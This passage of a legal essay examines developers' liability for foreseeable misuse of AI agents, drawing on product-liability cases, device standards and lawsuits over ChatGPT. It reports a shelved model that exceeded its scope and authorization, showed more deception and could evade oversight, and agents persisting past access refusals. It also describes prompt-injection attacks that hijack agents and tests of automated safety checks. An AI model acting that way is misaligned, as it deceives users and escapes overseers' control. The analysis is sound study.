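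4. Trace each mistake or departure through to the harm it could cause.
5. Estimate how severe and how probable the harm is, and compare the result with limits that the company set in advance.
6. Reduce the risks that exceed those limits, and check that the changes work and create no new dangers.
7. Test the finished interface with representative users, concentrating on the scenarios that could do serious harm.
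8. Keep collecting information after release, and reopen the analysis when it no longer matches what people do.

For the invented paperwork agent, part of the resulting table might look like this:

| What the user does | How harm could follow | Why the developer should expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves forms without opening them | A wrong procedure code leads to a refusal, and the deadline for an appeal passes | The advertising says the agent "handles" paperwork, and logs show approvals within two seconds |
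| Connects an elderly parent's email account | The agent accepts a pension option that the parent never saw and cannot reverse | Customers ask the support desk how to add a relative |
| Asks which medicines to stop before an operation | The patient stops a drug that she needs | The hospital's form lists her medicines, so the question comes up naturally |
| Forwards a letter in which a fraudster has hidden instructions | The agent sends bank details to the fraudster | Security researchers have published attacks of this kind |
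| Submits hundreds of false claims | Insurers pay out money they do not owe | Insurance fraud is common, and the agent makes it cheap to repeat |

The user in the fourth row has done nothing wrong, so a developer that looked only for misbehaving users would miss the danger. The last row describes a crime, and whether it counts as abnormal use depends partly on what the developer could still do to prevent it.

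In guidance accompanying ISO 14971, the probability of harm is *P*₁ × *P*₂, where *P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and *P*₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose customers submit a million forms a month without opening 40% of them, and the agent enters a wrong code in 0.5% of all forms. If customers are as likely to open a faulty form as a correct one, *P*₁ is 0.4 × 0.005, or 0.002, which means 2,000 wrong and unread forms a month. If 2% of those end in a lost appeal, 40 customers a month lose money. The risk for each form is one in 25,000, so a customer might use the agent for years without trouble, but the developer can be almost certain that some customers will lose money next month.

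ISO 14971 defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment, so the developer of an agent would have to add purely financial losses to that definition. Estimates of an agent's error rate would also be less reliable than those for a single-function device, because the rate varies between tasks and the developer has no data for tasks that nobody has tried. When a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of harm, the standard requires it to list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk.

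A finished hazard table can help an injured customer in court, since it records what the developer foresaw. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society relies heavily on them to find those risks. A developer who didn't know about a risk can still be liable, because negligence law also covers what a reasonable developer would have discovered. But the more novel the risk, the harder it is for a plaintiff to prove that a reasonable developer would have found it. Ramakrishnan therefore argues for regulation under which the government or neutral experts check that developers investigate properly.

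### The AI Act's risk management duty

The EU's AI Act requires a similar procedure for high-risk AI systems. Its definition of foreseeable misuse, in Article 3(13), is slightly broader than ISO 14971's because it includes interaction with other systems as well as human behaviour. For example, the developer may have to foresee that another company's agent could give the paperwork agent a misleading instruction.

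Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise from that use and from foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns after release, and adopt measures against risks.

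The duty to adopt measures refers only to the risks identified for the intended purpose, so a provider could argue that it must evaluate misuse but need not act on the result. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Article 14 requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise the risks of foreseeable misuse, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that could create risks.

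None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 9 will cover a general-purpose agent only if it counts as high-risk, which depends largely on the purposes its developer gives it.

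### How specifically must a developer foresee the harm?

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for an operation and the patient dies. The family would argue that anyone could foresee a scheduling agent making a dangerous mistake. The developer would describe the exact sequence of events inside the model and argue that nobody could have predicted it. Both descriptions may be accurate, so the outcome depends on which one the court adopts.

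Whether a misuse counts as foreseeable also depends on who decides. In an American negligence case, foreseeability can matter to three elements: duty (whether the defendant had to take care at all), breach (whether it took enough care) and proximate cause (whether its conduct is closely enough linked to the injury). A judge decides duty, while breach and proximate cause usually go to the jury. If the judge finds no duty because the harm wasn't foreseeable enough, the case can end before a jury hears any evidence about how the developer built and tested its agent.

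States disagree about whether courts should consider foreseeability when deciding if a defendant owed a duty of care. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that decision, and other states, including New Mexico and Kentucky, have followed. According to a survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, which Abungu relies on, most other states consider whether the defendant could foresee the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently consider whether the defendant's conduct created a general range of risk.

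Where courts still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a developer owed a duty, Abungu wants them to take the general approach to highly autonomous agents that injure people. They would accept that such an agent could foreseeably cause physical injury through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with human intentions), malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause. He argues that developers made "abstraction choices" that put performance ahead of interpretability and predictability, so it would be unfair to let them use their agents' unpredictability as a defence.

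This justification is only partly convincing. It is strongest where a developer could have used a more predictable design, such as a fixed set of scheduling rules with a model that only suggests changes. It is weaker where no one knows how to build an equally capable but transparent agent, because the developer's only real choice was whether to release the agent. The proposal would also make developers defend more weak cases for longer. Misalignment, malfunction and misuse together cover almost every way an agent could hurt someone, so the duty question would rarely stop a personal injury case. That may still be better than having a judge guess what was foreseeable before anyone has seen the developer's test results.

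Other scholars take a similar position at different stages of the legal analysis. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil applies this test to proximate cause, so it would help a plaintiff only after a court had recognised a duty. Maarten Herbosch argues that negligence law needs refining more than replacing, and that liability remains possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm.

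A California statute settles a small part of the dispute. It bars defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Ramakrishnan supports negligence for a different reason, which matters most for deliberate misuse. A foundation model (a model trained on broad data that can serve many purposes) often benefits people who never pay its developer. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them as well as the criminals who exploit them. Under strict liability, the developer could have to pay for the break-ins while others received much of the benefit of the repairs, so it might withhold a function that does more good than harm. Negligence lets a court count those wider benefits when it decides what care was reasonable. A developer that foresaw a crime could then avoid liability if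 it took sensible precautions and the function was valuable enough.

Negligence law would do little to help the customer who lost $9,000 over her knee operation, however foreseeable her loss was, because it imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person did them. That duty would help a consumer whom a sales agent had defrauded. The knee customer lost her money through an honest mistake with a procedure code, which is not much like fraud, so she would probably have to rely on another duty he suggests, not to release models that violate consumers' clear safety expectations.

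### Are users' choices their own?

Some critics reject the idea that makers should be liable for misuse. One, quoted by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), called it "an absurd overreach" that ignores people's agency. On this view, an adult who uses a product against its instructions has made a decision, and holding the maker liable for it raises the price for everyone who uses the product properly.

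Wentworth replies that individual choice is the wrong level to look at. He gives the example of a bomber with identical levers, side by side, for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake when landing, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. Each pilot could have been more careful, but with enough landings some pilot was bound to pull the wrong lever. He argues that liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that for a widely available product this is the maker. Liability would not amount to a ban, since a company could pay for the harm and keep selling a product whose benefits were greater.

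The argument works well for carelessness. Telling customers in the small print to check will not stop the 40 in the paperwork example from losing money every month. Wentworth also applies the argument to intentional misuse, and a commenter on the essay raised a good objection to that. Being careful takes effort every time, whereas refraining from malice takes almost none. A malicious user can also adapt to the maker's safeguards, and a single attack could do enough damage to bankrupt the company.

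In response, Wentworth suggested that the maker should pay the victims and then recover the money from the wrongdoer, in effect insuring the public against customers who cause more damage than they can pay for. The commenter doubted that the maker should be next in line, since a victim can sometimes prevent the harm more cheaply, for example by keeping an heirloom in a vault. The essay's main historical example doesn't support the extension either. Employers became liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and workplaces became safer, but the scheme excluded wilful misconduct.

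Wentworth's proposed system would largely remove the need for a foreseeability test, because the maker would pay whether or not it could have expected the misuse. Existing law is closer to the commenter's distinction between carelessness and malice.

### OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death.

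OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied causing the death and pleaded that, if anything connected with ChatGPT had contributed, the cause was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It noted that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited users from seeking help with self-harm or bypassing safeguards. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work.

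The claim that this use was unforeseeable looks weak under California's "highly extraordinary" standard. A company that writes a rule against seeking help with self-harm has foreseen that some users will seek it, and a product gives crisis advice because its developer prepared for those conversations. The 100 referrals may help OpenAI more as evidence that it took some care and, together with Adam's history, as support for its argument that ChatGPT did not cause his death. His parents can answer that a system able to detect the danger so often should have done more than repeat its advice.

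The pleadings prove neither account. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier suit over another teenager's death, did not resolve the issue. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims in 2025, but Ramakrishnan notes that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### The Florida State University shooting

The Florida State cases concern violence against other people. A gunman killed two people and wounded six on the university's campus in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT had advised the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, on which weapon to use and on where and when an attack would have the most victims. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said. According to PBS, she argues in her suit that the company should have built safeguards to alert someone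 that the police might be needed. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity, PBS reports. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one of the suits. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

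This dispute over generality has arisen in a real case, in which Joshi describes a general risk, that someone would use ChatGPT to prepare an attack, while OpenAI describes one man's plan. Florida law may favour her description on duty. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's supreme court held that a duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a general "zone of risk", and that the specific injury is considered under proximate cause. California's courts also judge duty by the category of conduct and the kind of harm. Abungu's proposal might therefore change less in these two states than in those that consider the particular injury when deciding duty.

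A stronger argument for OpenAI is the general rule that nobody has to prevent another person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The rule probably applies if the court decides that ChatGPT merely failed to raise an alarm, but if its answers helped with the plan, the plaintiffs can argue that they are suing over what OpenAI's own system did.

Joshi also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Weirum* would help her if the conversations show that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, since the radio station in that case lost after its broadcasts urged listeners to race. It would help much less if ChatGPT only answered factual questions, as OpenAI maintains.

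By late October, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. If the court accepted only the second argument, the plaintiffs could sue for negligence, but they would still have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack of this kind.

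## Changing the design before relying on a warning

Once a developer has listed the foreseeable misuses of its agent, it has to decide what to do about each one. A warning is usually the cheapest response, but device regulation and product liability law both put it last. The maker should first design out the danger if it reasonably can, then guard against what remains, and only then rely on warning users.

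### The order of safety measures

The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes this order compulsory. Under Annex I, a manufacturer must eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must take protective measures where appropriate, including alarms. Finally, it must provide safety information, such as warnings, and sometimes training. ISO 14971 has the same three steps.

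Feeding tubes show why a design change should come before a warning. A nurse who connects a feeding tube to an intravenous line can kill the patient. The manufacturer can make this mistake very hard to make by giving the tube a connector that doesn't fit intravenous lines. A label reading "not for intravenous use" helps only if the nurse reads it, and a tired nurse on a night shift may not.

Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risk only as far as they can without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. They therefore do not have to make a design change that would make the device safe but useless.

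Article 9 of the AI Act sets almost the same order for high-risk AI systems. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it can't eliminate, then inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. These duties have not yet taken effect, and a paperwork agent may never count as high-risk, so Article 9 is only an analogy for it. An American court could still apply a similar rule to the agent's developer.

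### Warnings and avoidable dangers

Under comment j to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, a seller could assume that users would read and heed its warning, and a product that was safe when they followed the warning was not defective. *Remove Child Before Washing* points out that comment l to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement conflicts with this. If a maker can reasonably implement a safer design, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. If it can't, adequate instructions and warnings will normally be enough.

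Comment l gives practical reasons for this. A warning may never reach users, and those it does reach may be inattentive or see little reason to obey it. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man mounted a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim after seeing a prominent warning against it. The warning included a picture of a person thrown into the air. The tire exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. He argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and in 1998 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the judgment in his favour.

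Comment l elaborates on section 2(b), the Restatement's definition of a design defect. That section applies to an agent only if the agent is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that the judge in *Garcia* held that a chatbot was a product. A court that disagreed could still consider the choice of design under negligence law.

### Two tests of a defective design

The consumer expectations test, the older of the two, covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. The plaintiff doesn't have to propose a better design. The test suits obvious failures, such as an agent that empties a customer's account when she told it to pay one bill. It is less helpful for deciding how often an agent may misread a procedure code, because most people have no settled expectation about that beyond what the advertising gave them. California courts reserve the test for cases that jurors can judge from everyday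 experience.

In *Barker v. Lull* (1978), the California Supreme Court said that a jury applying the risk-utility test may consider, among other things, how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and the consumer. An agent developer would rely heavily on the last of these factors.

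The rules differ on who must prove what. Section 2(b) requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Minnesota doesn't make proof of a feasible alternative part of the plaintiff's basic case, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law* (Steenson, 1998).

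The law firm Leesfield says that most courts were already applying a negligence standard to design cases while calling it strict liability. The best-known statement of that standard comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

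*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions prevent every accident, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose one electric heater in 100,000 tips over and starts a fire that does $400,000 of damage. The expected loss is $4 per heater, so the maker should fit a $2 switch that prevents these fires by cutting the power when the heater falls. The maker might answer that it already prints a warning on the heater. If the warning prevents 60% of the fires, the switch would save only another $1.60 per heater, less than it costs. If the warning prevents 10%, the switch would save another $3.60 and the maker should fit it.

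Whether the formula favours a design change over a warning depends on how many people the warning influences. A maker that wants to avoid the cost of changing the design has an incentive to overestimate that number.

### Safer designs for an agent

The invented paperwork agent's developer could make several changes before it resorted to small print.

| Design choice | What the paperwork agent would do | What it costs the user |
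|---|---|---|
| Block task types that the developer has never validated | Refuse to say which medicines to stop before an operation | She has to ring the hospital, even if the agent would have been right |
| Narrow default permissions | Read messages from the insurer and the hospital, but not the rest of her inbox | Setup takes longer, and some tasks fail until she grants more access |
| Confirmation before irreversible steps | Show her the completed form and wait before submitting it | She can't start the job and forget about it |
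| Spending limit | Stop at $200 a month unless she raises the limit | A legitimate $250 bill goes unpaid until she steps in |
| Handover to a person | Pass a form with conflicting procedure codes to trained staff | She waits longer and probably pays more |

Blocking tasks and narrowing permissions remove a danger much as the incompatible connector does, since an agent without access to an account can't empty it. Carmakers can similarly restrict driver assistance to certain types of road. But such limits take work to maintain. For example, programmers can run an agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

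A $200 limit on the agent's spending works even if nobody is watching, but it wouldn't have helped the customer with the knee operation, whose loss began with a wrong code. A handover could have helped her if the agent had noticed that the code on the form didn't match the hospital's letter. An agent that is confidently wrong won't hand anything over, so the developer would need a separate check to trigger the handover.

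A confirmation screen is closer to a warning than to a safeguard, in that it protects the user only if she reads it.

### How readily people approve requests

The most detailed published figures on confirmation prompts come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the unsafe ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

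Testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Only six testers caught a command that the check had missed, so requiring testers' approval as well as the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

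Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A customer may check a payment from her bank account more carefully than a command in a stranger's code, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for insurance forms. The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over, because users of any agent that asks often enough get used to clicking through its requests.

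People do seem to examine some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those users no doubt disliked the approach without seeing any danger in it, but they had at least read the plan. The paperwork agent would probably do better to show the customer one complete form, with the procedure code beside the hospital's description of the operation, than to interrupt her 20 times.

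Many users find confirmation prompts disruptive enough to avoid them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that frequent approval requests stop users from starting a large task and walking away. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A developer with figures like these would have difficulty arguing in court that it never expected customers to bypass its prompts.

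Anthropic responded by making the automated check, called auto mode, the default on most of its plans. The check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. While it is on, users can't approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

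Data from real use support the experiment's result, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, but the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Even after improvements, the automated check missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, had built to fool it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

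### Deciding not to release

The most drastic way to remove a danger is to keep the product off the market. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that internal tests had found more deception than in the previous model.

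The model's strengths may have been part of the problem. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence is useful when a website is slow, but it can also lead an agent to look for a way around a website's refusal to grant access.

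OpenAI attributed the decision to its own standards. If it had released the model anyway and someone had been hurt, the internal tests would have been powerful evidence against the company. American courts rarely hold that a whole category of product should not be sold, but a plaintiff wouldn't have needed to argue that. She could have argued that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, was the reasonable alternative design. OpenAI could have replied that the older model was lazier and, as the company had warned, could also sometimes evade human oversight.

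Developers can also release a model but withhold some of its capabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers while preparing to offer the model itself to paying customers. Ordinary users lose very little this way, but security workers outside the group can't use those capabilities for defence.

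### Do restrictions destroy the value of a general agent?

Developers can object that customers buy a general-purpose agent for jobs that nobody listed in advance. If the developer blocks every task it hasn't validated, it is left with a set of single-purpose tools. Heavy restrictions may not make people safer either, because frustrated users switch them off or move to a less careful competitor. Some of the lost productivity is also measurable. Anthropic says teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than teams that don't, though this may be because keener teams adopted it first.

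The law allows for this objection. The risk-utility test counts the disadvantages of a safer design, and the Hand formula includes lost usefulness in *B*. The objection seems right as an argument against a rule that an agent may do only what its developer has tested.

That argument is much weaker against restrictions on particular actions. A customer might delegate almost any task, but most of the lasting damage comes from a fairly short list of steps: paying, sending, submitting, deleting, signing and sharing private data. A developer can put strong checks on those steps and still leave the agent free to read, compare and draft for almost any purpose. The automated check in Claude Code works roughly this way. It assesses what a command would do without needing to consider what the project is about.

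Advice is the main exception. An agent that tells a patient to stop taking a heart drug can do harm without any action that a permission system would catch. For a few subjects like this, the developer probably has to block the task or validate it.

### Proving that a trained model could have been safer

In the Texas case, the injured man could point to tire designs that other manufacturers were using. An expert usually can't identify the part of a language model that produced a wrong procedure code, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the developer set through training. The plaintiff would have to show that different training would have prevented the error without causing worse ones elsewhere. Only a company with a great deal of computing power could run that experiment, and that company would most likely be the defendant.

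A comparison with a rival product is only partial evidence that a safer design was feasible. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in outside content could hijack coding agents. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automated review switched on. A victim of such an attack could cite this result to show that a safer agent was feasible. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the difference probably came from the models themselves. The victim would in effect be arguing that OpenAI should have trained a different model. OpenAI has also updated its automated review since the test.

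A plaintiff has an easier case if she criticises the software around the model rather than the model itself. Permissions, spending limits and blocked actions are ordinary engineering, and an expert can switch them on and measure the effect. The developer may already have built them. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine a company that ships its app with the safety features disabled because they put off new users. The jury can then see from the company's own test results that a safer version existed. Ramakrishnan adds that courts don't have to understand a model's inner workings to judge its developer. In car cases they look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the accident rate of the whole product line, and they could do the same here.

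A plaintiff must still prove that the missing precaution would have prevented her injury. If she says that the agent should have asked for confirmation, the developer can cite the approval figures to argue that she would have clicked "yes" like almost everyone else. This argument would be especially strong against the customer with the knee operation, who never opened her form. She would do better to propose a design that doesn't depend on her attention, such as one that automatically compares the code on the form with the hospital's letter.

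Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan proposes going further and relaxing the proof of carelessness too. If a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate safety expectations, the plaintiff could reach a jury without identifying an alternative training run or offering further evidence that the developer was careless.

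The EU's new liability directive already has a comparable rule for the injuries it covers. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the maker rebuts the presumption.

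## Writing warnings that reach users and change what they do

Some danger remains even after a developer has made every reasonable change to an agent's design, and the law then expects the developer to warn people about it. In the invented paperwork case, the small print included an instruction to check everything, but the customer with the knee operation still lost $9,000. If she had suffered an injury she could sue over, a court might well have found the warning inadequate.

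### What makes a warning adequate

California courts take their negligence rule from section 388 of the 1965 Restatement. A supplier that has reason to know its product is likely to be dangerous, and no reason to think users will realise this, must take reasonable care to tell them. Strict liability goes further. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court let patients sue over a drug's dangers if the maker knew of them or science could reasonably have revealed them. By analogy, an agent developer couldn't limit its warnings to failures its own staff had noticed.

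Courts look at a warning's content, prominence and timing, and at whether it reaches the right person. "Check everything" has very little content because it doesn't tell the customer what tends to go wrong or how a mistake could harm her. A better message would appear just before the agent submits the form and say, "Compare this procedure code with the one in your hospital's letter. If it is wrong, your insurer may refuse to pay."

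Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) reports that failure-to-warn claims against AI companies often depend on how visible, timely and frequent the warnings were, not just on whether the terms of service included them. The law firm suggests that companies consider warning users when risk is higher and repeating the warning in long sessions. The firm writes for the companies being sued, so it has little reason to exaggerate their legal duties.

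A maker generally doesn't have to warn of an obvious danger, such as the sharpness of a knife. Arnold & Porter expect AI companies to use this defence, particularly against experienced users and where the system has displayed a notice that it doesn't give professional advice. The defence is plausible for the general risk that AI makes mistakes but weaker for a particular failure, because a customer can know that agents err without knowing that hers confuses the codes for two knee operations. A developer that advertises its product as reliable would also struggle to argue that everyone knows it is unreliable.

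The plaintiff must show that a better warning would have made a difference, just as she must with a missing design precaution. Courts in many states presume that she would have followed an adequate warning unless the maker produces evidence that she wouldn't have. If the paperwork developer pointed out that she never opened the form, she could answer that people who skip small print may still read a short message about their own operation. People follow warnings less reliably than the presumption assumes, but without it she would have to prove how she would have reacted to a message she never saw.

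### When it is enough to warn a professional

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug normally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, even if the warning never reaches the patient. The rule makes sense because the doctor chooses the drug, knows the patient's history and can weigh the danger against the benefit.

A consumer agent rarely has anyone in that position. The customer with the knee operation gave her instructions directly to the agent, and nobody with any training checked the form before it went to the insurer. The rule would fit better if a hospital bought the agent for billing staff who reviewed every claim. A deployer that only builds the agent into its own app doesn't fill the doctor's role well, because it doesn't usually consider each task before the agent carries it out.

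### How sales talk can cancel a printed warning

Even a clear warning to the right person can fail if the company's salespeople work against it. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co* (1973). Phyllis Stevens had an operation for a chronic lung condition in September 1964, and her doctor, A. J. Beland, prescribed the antibiotic Chloromycetin to prevent infection. The drug could stop a patient's bone marrow from making enough blood cells, and she died of pneumonia in December 1965.

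Parke, Davis had warned of this danger for years. According to *Love v. Wolf*, an earlier California Court of Appeal case about the same drug, the FDA made the company put a warning on the label in 1952, and the company wrote to 200,000 physicians. But its salesmen kept urging doctors in person to use Chloromycetin, and said nothing about the danger. The company gave away calendars and rulers printed with the drug's name, ran full-page advertisements that mentioned no side effects, and left the warning out of the 1962 edition of a reference book that doctors relied on. One letter to the salesmen said that the authorities had cleared the drug with "no restrictions" on the number or range of diseases for which it could be used.

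A jury found both the company and Beland liable and awarded the family $400,000. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict, reasoning that a vigorous sales programme can persuade doctors to disregard a warning, so that the warning is "eroded or even nullified by overpromotion". Using the FDA's wording did not necessarily protect the company, because a regulator may require only a minimum warning.

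The company's best argument was Beland's testimony that he already knew the drug could kill. The court answered that the jury could conclude that the promotion had influenced him anyway, "consciously or subconsciously". It added that even if he prescribed the drug with full knowledge of the danger, his carelessness was the foreseeable and intended result of the company's promotion. Beland couldn't remember any specific message from Parke, Davis, but it was enough that drug salesmen had visited him and that he read journals carrying the advertisements.

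By analogy, the line "It handles your paperwork" could cancel an instruction to check the paperwork, and a customer might not have to remember exactly where she saw the line. The comparison is limited because *Stevens* concerned a lethal danger and more than a decade of promotion, and the court decided only whether the evidence could support the jury's finding of negligence. The trial judge had dismissed the strict liability and warranty claims, and the family did not appeal that ruling.

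A Pennsylvania decision on the drug Chloromycetin, *Incollingo v. Ewing* (1971), may be even more useful for agents. The court reasoned that if salesmen were an effective way to sell the drug, a jury could find that they were also an effective way to deliver the warning. An agent talks to its user during every task, far more often than a salesman visits a doctor. If it reports "All done, your claim is taken care of" when it has only submitted a form, it undermines the developer's written warning. The message could instead tell the user to watch for a refusal and give the deadline for an appeal.

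### Testing instructions on the people who will use them

The maker of a medical device can't assume that a well-written instruction works. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that makers watch representative users work with the finished product. The agency revised this guidance in August 2026 but kept its core expectations for testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). The guidance isn't legally binding, even on device makers.

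Participants work under realistic conditions and carry out every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They can consult the instructions if real users would have them, but nobody tells them to. The company's own employees generally shouldn't take part. Afterwards an interviewer asks open questions about what happened and, where necessary, what the participants understood, since an observer can't always tell from people's behaviour whether they understood a warning.

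The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and counts patients and professionals as separate groups. It relies on a 2003 experiment in which Faulkner had 60 people use the same software. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never fewer than 90%. Samples of five found about 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%.

A test of this size usually finds common problems but often misses rare ones. If a confusing screen misleads one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 participants will be misled is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If it misleads one user in a hundred, the chance falls to 14%. A developer whose customers submit a million forms a month would need a much larger experiment in addition to the small test, more like Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

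After a failed test, a maker that rewords its manual must give the FDA new data showing that the rewording works. Even a warning that people have read and understood can fail. In one of the agency's examples, several people who have read about the risk of infection still skip the disinfectant wipe before a blood glucose test, explaining, "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept the remaining risk because further changes to the meter's instructions and controls would probably not help, and the benefits of using the meter outweigh the risk.

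No law requires the developer of an office agent to run such a test, but it would be cheap. The paperwork developer could recruit 15 patients who file their own claims and 15 people who manage a parent's accounts, give each a form with a wrong procedure code, and count how many notice the error.

### How often AI answers include a disclaimer

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025.

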